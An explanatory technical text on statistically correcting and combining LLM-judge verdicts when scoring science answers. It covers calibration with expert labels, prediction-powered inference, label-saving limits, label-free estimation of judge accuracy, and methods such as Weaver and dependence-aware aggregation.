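In science, the error is often in the premises. If a model translates the gas derivation and enters "TV^(γ − 1) is constant" as a premise, the checker will correctly confirm that 189 K follows. If the model instead enters the full law, which applies only to a reversible expansion, the checker will reject the step until someone proves that the expansion is reversible. But the model has to know to include that condition, and one that shares the candidate's misconception will leave it out.

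## How can a small set of expert labels correct a judge's scores?

Expert labels on a sample of answers show how often a judge errs, and simple arithmetic can then remove the average error from its scores. But the labels limit how precise the corrected score can be. For the judges described so far that work without an answer key, adding the judge's verdicts to the labels would save at most about a third of the experts' work, and usually much less. The correction also applies only to a model's overall score and doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

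### Working back from the judge's score

A judge accepts a share p = θa + (1 − θ)f of all answers. Anyone who knows a and f can solve this for the base rate:

θ = (p − f) / (a − f)

The invented judge with a = 80% and f = 30% accepted 35% of the weaker model's answers. The formula gives (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.10, which is that model's true score. For the stronger model, it gives (0.67 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.74, also the true score.

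Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive and the test's known error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model judges. It also shows that the uncorrected score is too high for weaker models, whose true score is below f / (f + 1 − a), and too low for stronger models, whose true score is above it. For the invented judge, this threshold is 60%.

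In practice, experts have to estimate a and f from a calibration set. Suppose they label 50 answers as wrong, and the judge accepted 15 of them. The estimate of f is then 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065. An error in f changes the corrected score by (1 − θ) / (a − f) times as much, which is 1.8 times here. The standard error of the corrected score is therefore about 0.12, which is larger than the true score of 0.10. If the estimate of f were one standard error too high, at 36.5%, the formula would return an impossible score of −3%, and if it were one standard error too low, at 23.5%, the result would be 20%.

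The experts could have estimated the model's score better without the judge. If 10% of the model's answers are correct, they would need to label about 56 random answers to find 50 wrong ones. The share of correct answers among those 56 estimates the model's score with a standard error of only 0.04.

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty from having limited numbers of judged answers, labelled wrong answers and labelled correct answers. The calculation adds two imaginary answers to each labelled group, one that the judge accepted and one that it rejected, to make the interval reliable in small samples. With 1,000 judged answers, 50 labelled wrong answers and 50 labelled correct ones, the weaker model's 95% interval would run from 0 to about 31%.

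That interval is wide, but it accurately reflects how little information the labels provide. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with a judge at a = 90% and f = 30% and a calibration set of 200 labels, intervals around the corrected score contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

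The width also depends on how the labels are split between correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a pilot set of about ten answers of each kind, then choosing the rest so that the ratio of wrong to correct answers is about (1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − a)). For the weaker model, that means 69 wrong and 31 correct answers out of 100.

This rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose score p is close to θ. The invented judge's score is far too high, and the best division, calculated exactly, is about 91 wrong answers and 9 correct ones. The standard error would be 9.0 points with that division, 10.0 with the suggested one and 11.7 with 50 of each. A random sample would contain about 90 wrong answers anyway, so a deliberate division would help little here. It would also be hard to arrange, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until an expert has labelled them.

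### Correcting the average error directly

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate estimates of a and f. Experts label a random sample of the answers, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts on all the unlabelled answers, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. For the weaker model this gives 0.35.
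2. For each labelled answer, subtract the verdict from the label, and average the differences. A typical sample of 100 contains 10 correct answers, and the judge accepts 8 of those and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. The average difference is (10 − 35) / 100 = −0.25.
3. Add the two averages, which gives 0.10.

The corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones being scored. But if the judge's errors vary more from answer to answer than the labels do, the estimate is less precise than one based on the labels alone.

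A later version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Suppose 12 of the 100 labelled answers are correct, and the judge accepts 40 of the 100 but only 35% of all answers. The sample probably contains more correct answers than usual, so the 12% estimate should be lowered. Plain PPI subtracts the full five-point difference in acceptance rates and gives 7%. But only 23% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 3% of rejected ones, so each extra acceptance raises the expected number of correct answers by only about 0.2. PPI++ therefore subtracts one point and gives 11%.

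The next table shows each method's standard error, in percentage points, when experts label 100 random answers and the invented judge scores a very large number of others.

| Method | θ = 10% | θ = 50% | θ = 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 9.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Plain PPI | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| PPI++ | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Only PPI++ clearly improves on using the expert labels alone, and the improvement is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, no method that uses the same information is more precise than PPI++. It also proves that the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect.

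Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, not on science answers. They used about 10% of the human votes as labels, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Intervals around the uncorrected score were much too narrow, and for some combinations of judge and model they never contained the true win rate.

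However, 10% of the votes is 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models. By the usual formula, that many labels without any judge would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ made better use of the judges' verdicts than the other corrections did, but the verdicts don't seem to have reduced the number of labels needed.

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works when the calibration set has a different base rate from the set being scored. For example, if the experts labelled answers from a model that gets half of them right, and a and f were the same for both models, the judge would accept 55% of that model's answers and overstate its score by five points. PPI would subtract five points from the weaker model's 35% and give 30%, although the true score is 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10%. Developers who label answers once and reuse the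 labels for later models therefore have a reason to choose it, but only if a and f stay the same.

### A judge rarely doubles the value of a label

The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the labels and the judge's verdicts. With a very large number of verdicts, the share of labels it saves is ρ²:

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(a − f)² / (p(1 − p))

For the invented judge, ρ² is 10% for the weaker model and 22% for the stronger one. So for the weaker model, 90 labels with the judge's help would be as informative as 100 without it, and for the stronger model, 78 would be enough. More verdicts from the judge can't reduce these numbers further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

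*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many expert labels a judge can save. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model being evaluated is right, then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed for a given precision. The proof covers every unbiased method that uses labels for randomly chosen questions and yes-or-no verdicts.

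This condition matters most for the strongest models. Suppose a new model gets 90% of its answers right. A program that accepts every answer would agree with 90% of the labels, so the limit applies unless the judge agrees with more than 90%. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, a judge no stronger than the new model is unlikely to do that. Judges are therefore least likely to save much expert time on the strongest models, which is where people most want to replace experts.

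The same limit applies when most answers are wrong, because swapping "correct" and "wrong" doesn't change the calculation. A judge that is more accurate than a coin toss but no more accurate than rejecting every answer can at most double the value of a label. This limit applies to the best judge that Nie and colleagues tested on HLE, because rejecting every answer would have been slightly more accurate.

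If the labels come from a random sample of the same model's answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the labels alone only when ρ² is above one half. So whenever Dorner and colleagues' limit applies, a developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use this correction. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers would have to be more than 85% accurate for the correction to beat the labels alone when half the answers are correct, and more than about 93% accurate when only a tenth are. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and on an easier test of the same kind even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

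Two is an upper limit, and most judges are well below it. The next table applies the formula for ρ² to judges from earlier sections.

| Judge and task | θ | a | f | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt, HLE | 13% | 91% | 89% | under 1% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pipeline, HLE | 13% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE | 46% | 67% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPQA Diamond | 78% | 54% | 5% | 17% |
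| GPT-5.2 Pro, university-level proofs | 68% | 91% | 38% | 32% |

Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. All four judges of HLE and GPQA answers fall below 0.2, while GPT-5.2 Pro falls between the two thresholds. GPT-5.4-mini's acceptances are valuable because they were almost always right, but it rejected so many correct answers that its verdicts are nearly useless for estimating the evaluated model's overall score.

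Dorner and colleagues also measured ρ on MMLU and MT-Bench. On MMLU, the leading models of 2024 more than doubled the value of a label only when they judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to doubling it when judging some models but never did.

Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving in expert labels in every case on MMLU. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the value of a label when it judged Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate. The limit on the saving also rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four. Such a judge is most realistic for questions whose answers are easy to check.

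### Testing a claim and bounding the errors

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model is good enough. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test that limits the risk of certifying a model that isn't. The user chooses a maximum failure rate, such as 25%, and an acceptable risk of wrongly certifying a model, such as 5%. The test calculates the share of answers the judge would reject if the model failed at exactly the maximum rate, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The model passes only if the judge rejects less than the lowered share.

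With the invented judge, a model that fails on exactly 25% of questions would have 32.5% of its answers rejected. If experts have labelled 100 random answers and the judge has assessed another 10,000, the margin is about eight percentage points. A model would then need a true score of about 92% to have an even chance of passing the user's 75% requirement. If the user relied on the 100 labels alone, the model would need about 82%. If the user knew a and f exactly, 77% would be enough.

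Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "oracle gap". The gap appeared in all their experiments, which used tests of harmful content instead of science questions. Methods based on PPI were more likely to pass models that were good enough, but Feng and colleagues prefer to estimate the judge's two error rates because these show what is wrong with a poor judge.

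Bounds on a and f can also help. If a developer knew only that a was between 75% and 85% and f was between 25% and 34%, an acceptance share of 35% would mean a true score between 2% and 20%. This range is wide, but it excludes the negative values that the formula can return when f is estimated from only a few labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such bounds into the estimate. The method finds the values of θ, a and f that best explain both the labels and the verdicts, with a and f restricted to ranges estimated from the labels. This makes the estimate less sensitive to chance, but may bias it somewhat if the true rates lie outside those ranges. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped answers by the judge's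 confidence and estimated the rates separately for each group. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method requires no extra labels, though it would not make a poor judge good.

### Comparing two models

Developers often compare two models and would like to use one calibration set for both. If they apply the same a and f to both models, the corrected difference is the difference in acceptance shares divided by a − f. Dividing by a − f enlarges a real difference that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges a false one.

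Suppose models A and B each get half their answers right. The judge accepts 80% of correct answers from both, but it accepts 40% of A's wrong answers and only 30% of B's, because A's mistakes are more convincing. Overall, it accepts 60% of A's answers and 55% of B's, so A appears to lead by five points. If the developer corrects both scores with the rates measured on B, A's score becomes 60% and B's becomes 50%, which doubles the false lead to ten points. Zhou and colleagues found differences in f, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, much larger than the ten points assumed here.

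Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the problem using questions from MMLU-Pro, including 717 in biology. The judges assessed Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without an answer key, seeing each model's reasoning with the final choice removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions, with labels taken from the answer key, for calibration. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

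| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, labels from each model | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

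In biology, Gemma was the better model, but it scored clearly below Qwen both before correction and after the shared correction. The judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma produced a corrected score of 24%, when Gemma's true score was 77%. The wrong model also came out ahead with the other judge, Gemma 4 31B.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the judge had to decide whether the reasoning was sound enough to imply the right answer, while the label recorded only whether the final choice was right. If Gemma reached more correct choices through poor or incomplete reasoning, the judge may have been right to reject them. The correction would still have failed, because it relies on the judge treating both models' correct answers alike.

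In biology, PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the winner's lead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, so PPI++ gave the judge's verdicts little weight and relied mostly on the labelled third of the questions. Gemma probably did better on that third than on the rest.

Fiedler recommends reporting a − f for each model, with a confidence interval, before using one calibration set for two models. If the values clearly differ, the shared correction isn't safe. They did differ in biology. In mathematics, the shared correction gave a false winner even though the difference was within the range of chance. The check also requires labels for both models, so a developer can save labels only on later comparisons, if at all.

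A comparison between two models is more precise when experts label both models' answers to the same questions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to the difference between two models' scores on each item. The share of labels saved is the squared correlation between the true differences and the differences in the judge's scores. The judge can therefore overrate both models equally on a question, because the error cancels out, or overrate one model by the same amount on every question, because the labels are used to estimate and remove the average error. Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, where a judge's score has many possible values, so their results don't show how many labels it would save with yes-or-no verdicts on science answers.

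A judge's scores need correction even when it agrees closely with experts. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with 95% of labels could score one model five points too high and another five points too low. In the worst case, such a judge would rank two models reliably only if their true scores were more than ten points apart.

Significance tests on uncorrected scores can make such errors look like real findings. Arawjo found that for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge produces little random variation, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant finding that was entirely false.

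### Choosing which science answers to label

The safest choice is a random sample of the answers that the score will cover, with every field and model represented in proportion. All the methods above work with such a sample, but it may contain few answers of the kind that matter most. At a base rate of 10%, 15 random labels, the minimum that Arawjo's software accepts, would include only one or two correct answers, which is far too few to estimate a well.

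A developer can improve on this by grouping the answers, sampling some groups more heavily and then weighting each group by its share of all the answers. The judge's verdict is an obvious way to group them. The invented judge accepts 35% of the weaker model's answers, and nearly all the uncertainty about correctness is in that group, because 97% of the rejected answers are wrong. The estimate is most precise when experts label about 57 accepted answers and 43 rejected ones. This takes about 25% fewer labels than ignoring the judge, while PPI++ with a simple random sample takes 10% fewer.

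The best sample also depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, experts should label only accepted answers. Labeling 100 of them gives a standard error of about four percentage points. A random sample of 100 answers would include only about 35 accepted ones, and the standard error would be about seven points.

Researchers can also divide the answers by whether two judges agree. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models in finance, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 both judged 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and another 252 responses on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. Each labelled agreement counted about 11 times as much as a disagreement, because the judges had agreed on about 2,750 responses. DeepSeek's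 verdicts matched 91.4% of the labels with this weighting, and would have matched about 77% without it.

The published rates imply that DeepSeek was wrong on about 100 of the responses on which the judges disagreed and on nearly 160 of those on which they agreed, so labelling only the disagreements would have missed most of its errors. Judges of science answers also share many of their errors, so experts always have to label some answers that every judge accepts.

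A judge can be uncertain about an answer because it lacks knowledge or because experts themselves disagree, and more expert labels help only in the first case. The answers on which the judge is least certain are therefore not always the best ones to label. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) uses the labels collected so far to separate the two sources of uncertainty. On a set of items with known human disagreement, choosing answers by the judge's lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing them by its total uncertainty. Labelling the items with the fewest labels worked just as well as choosing by lack of knowledge.

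Lail also found that the judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error, although grouping answers by confidence had helped Shen and colleagues. A developer can check on a pilot set whether confidence predicts errors before relying on it. Grouping by a poor signal wastes some effort but doesn't bias the score, as long as experts label some randomly chosen answers from every group and each group is weighted correctly.

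If the experts use early results to decide what to label next, the standard formulas for prediction-powered inference (PPI) no longer apply. Most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier labels, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer versions allow for this dependence. A simple alternative is to use a pilot set to fix each group's sample size, then choose the remaining answers at random within each group.

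Another choice in labelling science answers is whether to label one answer to each of many questions or several answers to each of fewer questions. An expert who has worked out a hard problem can label a second answer to it quickly. But the same misunderstanding will often lead the judge to accept several wrong answers to a question, so labels for ten answers to one question are less informative than labels for one answer to each of ten questions. When working out the solution takes most of the expert's time, two or three answers per question may still be a good compromise.

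All these corrections treat the expert's label as the truth. If experts accept every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, a model with a true score of 10% will get a corrected score of about 14.5%, no matter how many answers they label. For a difficult derivation, a second expert's opinion on the same answer may therefore be more useful than a label on a new answer.

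## Can a judge's accuracy be estimated with no labels at all?

A judge's accuracy can be estimated without labels if several judges assess the same answers and their errors are independent. Agreement among three judges is then enough to estimate each judge's error rates and the share of correct answers. But language models share many errors, so the calculation counts popular wrong answers as correct. A few labels can expose this problem, and Weaver, the most successful method of this kind on science questions, uses some labels.

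### Treating correctness as hidden

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to judges, it treats each answer as either correct or wrong and looks for the base rate θ and the acceptance rates a and f for each judge that best explain the verdicts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess how likely each answer is to be correct, for example from the share of judges that accept it.
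2. Treat these guesses as if they were labels, and estimate θ and every judge's a and f from them.
3. Use these rates to work out again how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) gives a more direct calculation, which also shows where the information comes from.

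Suppose two judges err independently given the truth. Among the correct answers, one judge's verdict then doesn't help to predict the other's, and the same holds among the wrong answers. Both judges accept a share θa₁a₂ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂ of all answers. Their individual acceptance shares, p₁ and p₂, are each θa + (1 − θ)f, as before. The covariance of their verdicts is the share that both accept minus p₁p₂, which simplifies to:

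c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)(a₁ − f₁)(a₂ − f₂)

The two judges agree more often than chance only because both of their verdicts depend on whether the answer is correct. If either judge accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the covariance between their verdicts would be zero.

A third judge adds two more equations of the same form, for c₁₃ and c₂₃. Let g₁ = √(θ(1 − θ)) × (a₁ − f₁), and define g₂ and g₃ in the same way. Then c₁₂ = g₁g₂, c₁₃ = g₁g₃ and c₂₃ = g₂g₃, so g₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃. The right-hand side can be computed from the verdicts alone.

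For example, if three copies of the invented judge (a = 80%, f = 30%) err independently and θ = 10%, each pair accepts 14.5% of answers together, compared with the 12.25% expected by chance. Every covariance is therefore 0.0225, and g is 0.15. If the user knows that θ is 10%, then a − f = 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. Each judge accepts 35% of answers, so f = 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 30% and a = 80%, which are the true values.

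### What else the calculation needs

The user usually doesn't know θ, and the agreement between pairs of judges isn't enough to find it. In the example, θ = 50%, a = 50% and f = 20% would give the same covariances and acceptance shares. Any θ between about 5% and 84% fits with some choice of a and f.

Jaffe and colleagues show that verdicts from three judges can determine θ if the judges are jointly independent, not just independent in pairs. When θ is 10%, all three judges accept 7.55% of answers. When θ is 50%, with a and f as above, they accept 6.65%. The estimate therefore depends on a difference of about nine answers in 1,000. By the usual approximation, a 95% interval for θ would run from about 3% to 40% with 1,000 answers, and from about 7% to 15% with 10,000. Verdicts are cheap, so the larger sample may be affordable if there are enough answers to judge.

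One ambiguity remains however many answers there are. The verdicts would look the same if 90% of the answers were correct and each judge accepted 30% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. The calculation can sort the answers into two groups, but it doesn't show which group is correct. Jaffe and colleagues resolve this by assuming that more than half of the judges are better than chance, meaning that a is larger than f.

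That assumption can fail on hard science questions. For some judges in Sedoc and colleagues' tests on HLE, accepted answers were less likely to be correct than rejected ones. Accuracy is also hard to estimate when judges are only slightly better than chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the plain prompt accepted 91% of correct HLE answers and 89% of wrong ones. The verdicts of two independent judges with those rates would have a covariance of about 0.00005, which is smaller than the sampling error even with a million answers.

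### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose that the three invented judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts on wrong answers. This adds (1 − θ) × 0.5 × f(1 − f) = 0.0945 to each covariance. The part that reflects the truth is still 0.0225, so more than four fifths of each covariance now comes from shared mistakes.

A correlation of 0.5 would arise if a third of the wrong answers were plausible and each judge accepted 76% of those but only 7% of the other wrong answers. Because the judges accept correct answers at nearly the same rate as plausible wrong ones, their verdicts seem to separate the answers into just two groups. One is the 40% of answers that each judge accepts about 77% of the time, and the other is the 60% that are obviously wrong. The method treats the first group as the correct answers.

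| | True value | Value the method finds |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, θ | 10% | about 40% |
| True acceptance rate, a | 80% | about 77% |
| False acceptance rate, f | 30% | about 7% |
| Precision of one judge | 23% | about 88% |
| Precision when all three accept | 28% | nearly 100% |

The method has estimated how well each judge tracks the panel's shared opinion. More answers would only make the wrong estimates more precise, and adding judges with the same weakness would produce the same error. A test of the model's fit wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a model with two groups of answers and independent judges fits these verdicts almost perfectly.

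Much weaker correlations also do harm when most answers are wrong. In this example, a correlation of 0.12 on wrong answers would add as much to the covariance as the answers' actual correctness does. For judges with the a and f of the strictest pipeline that Nie and colleagues tested on HLE, a correlation of about 0.09 would have the same effect. Measured correlations are often higher than that. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choices between two responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

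With labels, a user can compare each judge with the truth separately, so shared mistakes don't bias the estimates of a and f. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) makes this point about the three-judge calculation, where wrongly assuming independence adds an error that estimates from labelled data don't have.

A handful of labels would expose the failure in the table. The method estimates that nearly every answer accepted by all three judges is correct, but the true share is 28%. An expert who labelled ten of these answers would find about three correct on average. Knowing the base rate would also help, because with θ fixed at 10%, the covariances would require a to exceed f by 114 percentage points, which is impossible.

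### Why there is no general solution

Any estimate made without labels needs an assumption about how judges' errors are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if the errors may depend on each other in any way, the verdicts contain no information about θ. The judges might produce the same pattern of verdicts on correct answers as on wrong ones, and then every value of θ from 0 to 100% fits equally well. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many acceptances as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two could still be equal. A 95% confidence interval that had to be valid in all these cases would cover the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

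Even rough information about the judges from outside the unlabelled answers helps. As in the correction with labels, limits on a and f give limits on θ, and one-sided limits are enough. If we know that a judge accepts at least 80% of correct answers and at most 30% of wrong ones, and it accepts 35% of a model's answers, the model's true score must lie between 7% and 44%.

Such limits are tighter if the user records which judge gave each verdict. Two acceptances from reliable judges are better evidence than two from unreliable ones, but a simple count of acceptances is the same for both. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer used three models to label toxic comments, accounting for each model's error rates roughly halved the range between the limits.

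### Weaver: many weak judges and a few labels

Weaver, first released in June 2025, applies the hidden-correctness idea to picking the best of many answers. In the current version of the paper, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times. Then 33 open-weight models, a mix of reward models and ordinary language models acting as judges, scored every response without access to the answer key.

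The method first rescales all scores to between 0 and 1 so they can be compared. It then turns each score into an acceptance or a rejection, using a threshold chosen with the help of labelled examples. Next, if the base rate is between 20% and 80%, it drops any judge that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of responses, because such a judge gives nearly the same verdict every time and adds little except noise.

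To weight the remaining judges, Weaver assumes their errors are independent and finds the values of a and f that best reproduce how often each judge accepts and how often each pair agrees. It takes θ from the labelled examples instead of inferring it. Weaver then uses Bayes' rule to combine the verdicts into a probability that each response is correct, and picks the response with the highest probability.

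| Method | Correct on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| First response | 42.9% |
| Most common answer among 100 responses | 47.4% |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 41.3% |
| Best single reward model on another test | 49.7% |
| Weaver | 72.1% |
| A perfect judge choosing from the same 100 responses | 81.0% |

Weaver closed almost three quarters of the gap between majority voting and a perfect judge. Even a perfect judge would score below 100%, because some questions had no correct response to choose. Weaver came within two points of o3-mini, which scored 74.0% with one attempt per question. Current models score far higher than either.

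The gain was smaller with weaker models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses and no judge had more than about 8 billion parameters, Weaver scored 47.1%, majority voting 30.5% and a perfect judge 95.2%. Weaver therefore failed to pick a correct response on about half of the problems where the small model had produced one.

Weaver's labels come from 1% of the test set, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues put at five to ten questions. Each answer key labels all 100 responses to its question, so this gives 500 to 1,000 labeled responses. They had also used labels to exclude reward models that did no better than random selection on the benchmarks' training questions.

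These labels matter. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every judge, Weaver's score on GPQA Diamond fell to 52.0%, less than five points above majority voting. With 1% of the test set labelled, it reached 67.1% in one experiment and 72.7% in another, so it's unclear whether 1% is enough. Labelling 5% gave 72.7% in both, and labelling more brought no further gain.

Filtering out judges mattered about as much. Without it, Weaver again scored 52.0%. Dropping only the judges that rejected almost everything raised the score to 60.6%. Those that accepted almost everything apparently did more damage, since dropping only them raised it to 69.7%. Dropping both kinds raised it to 72.7%.

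The agreement between judges still provided information that the labels did not. Logistic regression, a standard way to learn weights from labelled data, scored only 55.9% on GPQA Diamond when it had the labels for 1% of the test set. Weaver did much better with a similar number of labels because it also learned from the judges' agreement on unlabelled responses.

Weaver may have done so well despite assuming independence partly because of the choice of judges, whose scores on GPQA had an average correlation of only 0.04. This may be because developers had trained the reward models on different data and for different purposes. Scores from a panel of leading chat models would probably be much more correlated. Picking a correct response also tolerates more error than estimating accuracy does, because Weaver only has to rank a correct response above the wrong ones. Its estimates of a and f can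 therefore be far off without changing the choice. Jaffe and colleagues likewise found that their method combined ordinary classifiers well on real data where the errors weren't fully independent.

Other evidence suggests using a small set of labels to calibrate the judges instead. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that calibrating every judge in a panel usually works better than keeping only the most accurate ones. This doesn't directly contradict Weaver's results, because Weaver's filter removes judges for accepting too many or too few answers, regardless of their accuracy.

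### Modelling what judges have in common

Several methods from 2026 try to estimate both the judges' accuracy and the dependence between them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges that makes the two more or less likely to accept the same answer than the answer's correctness alone would explain. In the most flexible version, these terms can differ between correct and wrong answers.

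Dependence between judges can even be useful in principle. Suppose many judges each accept half of all correct answers and half of all wrong ones, so no single judge is useful alone. On any correct answer, nearly all of them give the same verdict, whether accept or reject, while on wrong answers they split. A method that assumes independence would get no information from their verdicts, but one that measures how strongly they agree could classify almost every answer.

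The researchers tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks outside science. They fitted the methods' models without labels and used human labels or known errors only to score the results.

| Accuracy | Relevance of a passage | Toxic comments | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
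| Same dependence for both kinds of item | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Different dependence for each kind | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains are substantial, but they depend on the assumption that judges' verdicts interact only in pairs. Six judges can produce 64 combinations of verdicts, which gives 63 independent frequencies for fitting the 43 unknowns in the most flexible model. With three judges, that model would have 13 unknowns and only seven frequencies, so many different solutions would fit.

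More judges don't guarantee the right solution either. In the example with plausible wrong answers, a false explanation, with a base rate of 40% and independent errors, fit the verdicts almost perfectly. The more flexible model includes that explanation as a special case, with every pair term set to zero, so the verdicts would do little to distinguish it from the true one.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a few hidden factors affect many judges at once. One is the answer's true quality, and the others are features such as length or style that sway judges regardless of quality. Their method separates these factors from direct links between small groups of judges. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

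The difficulty is deciding which factor is quality. By default, the version of CARE for continuous scores picks the factor that accounts for the most shared variation in the judges' scores. That is reasonable when judges mostly respond to quality, but in the example, shared mistakes contribute 0.0945 to the covariance and the truth only 0.0225, so the rule would pick plausibility. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated answers where the rule may fail. Hard science questions are likely to be such cases.

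### Does consistency show accuracy?

Developers without labels often report how consistent a judge is. The simplest test is to ask it for the same verdict several times, but a judge often repeats its mistakes, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on HLE. Consistency across a panel of judges has the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a standard measure of disagreement, is zero whenever the judges are unanimous, even if they are all wrong.

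Some evaluators also borrow statistics from educational testing, such as KR-20, which measures whether someone who passes one item on a test is more likely to pass the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested KR-20 on science answers. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 questions, and each question had a checklist of ten claims that an answer might contain. Because Zhu chose which claims to include in each answer, the correct verdict on every checklist item was known for certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers and returned usable verdicts on 180 of them.

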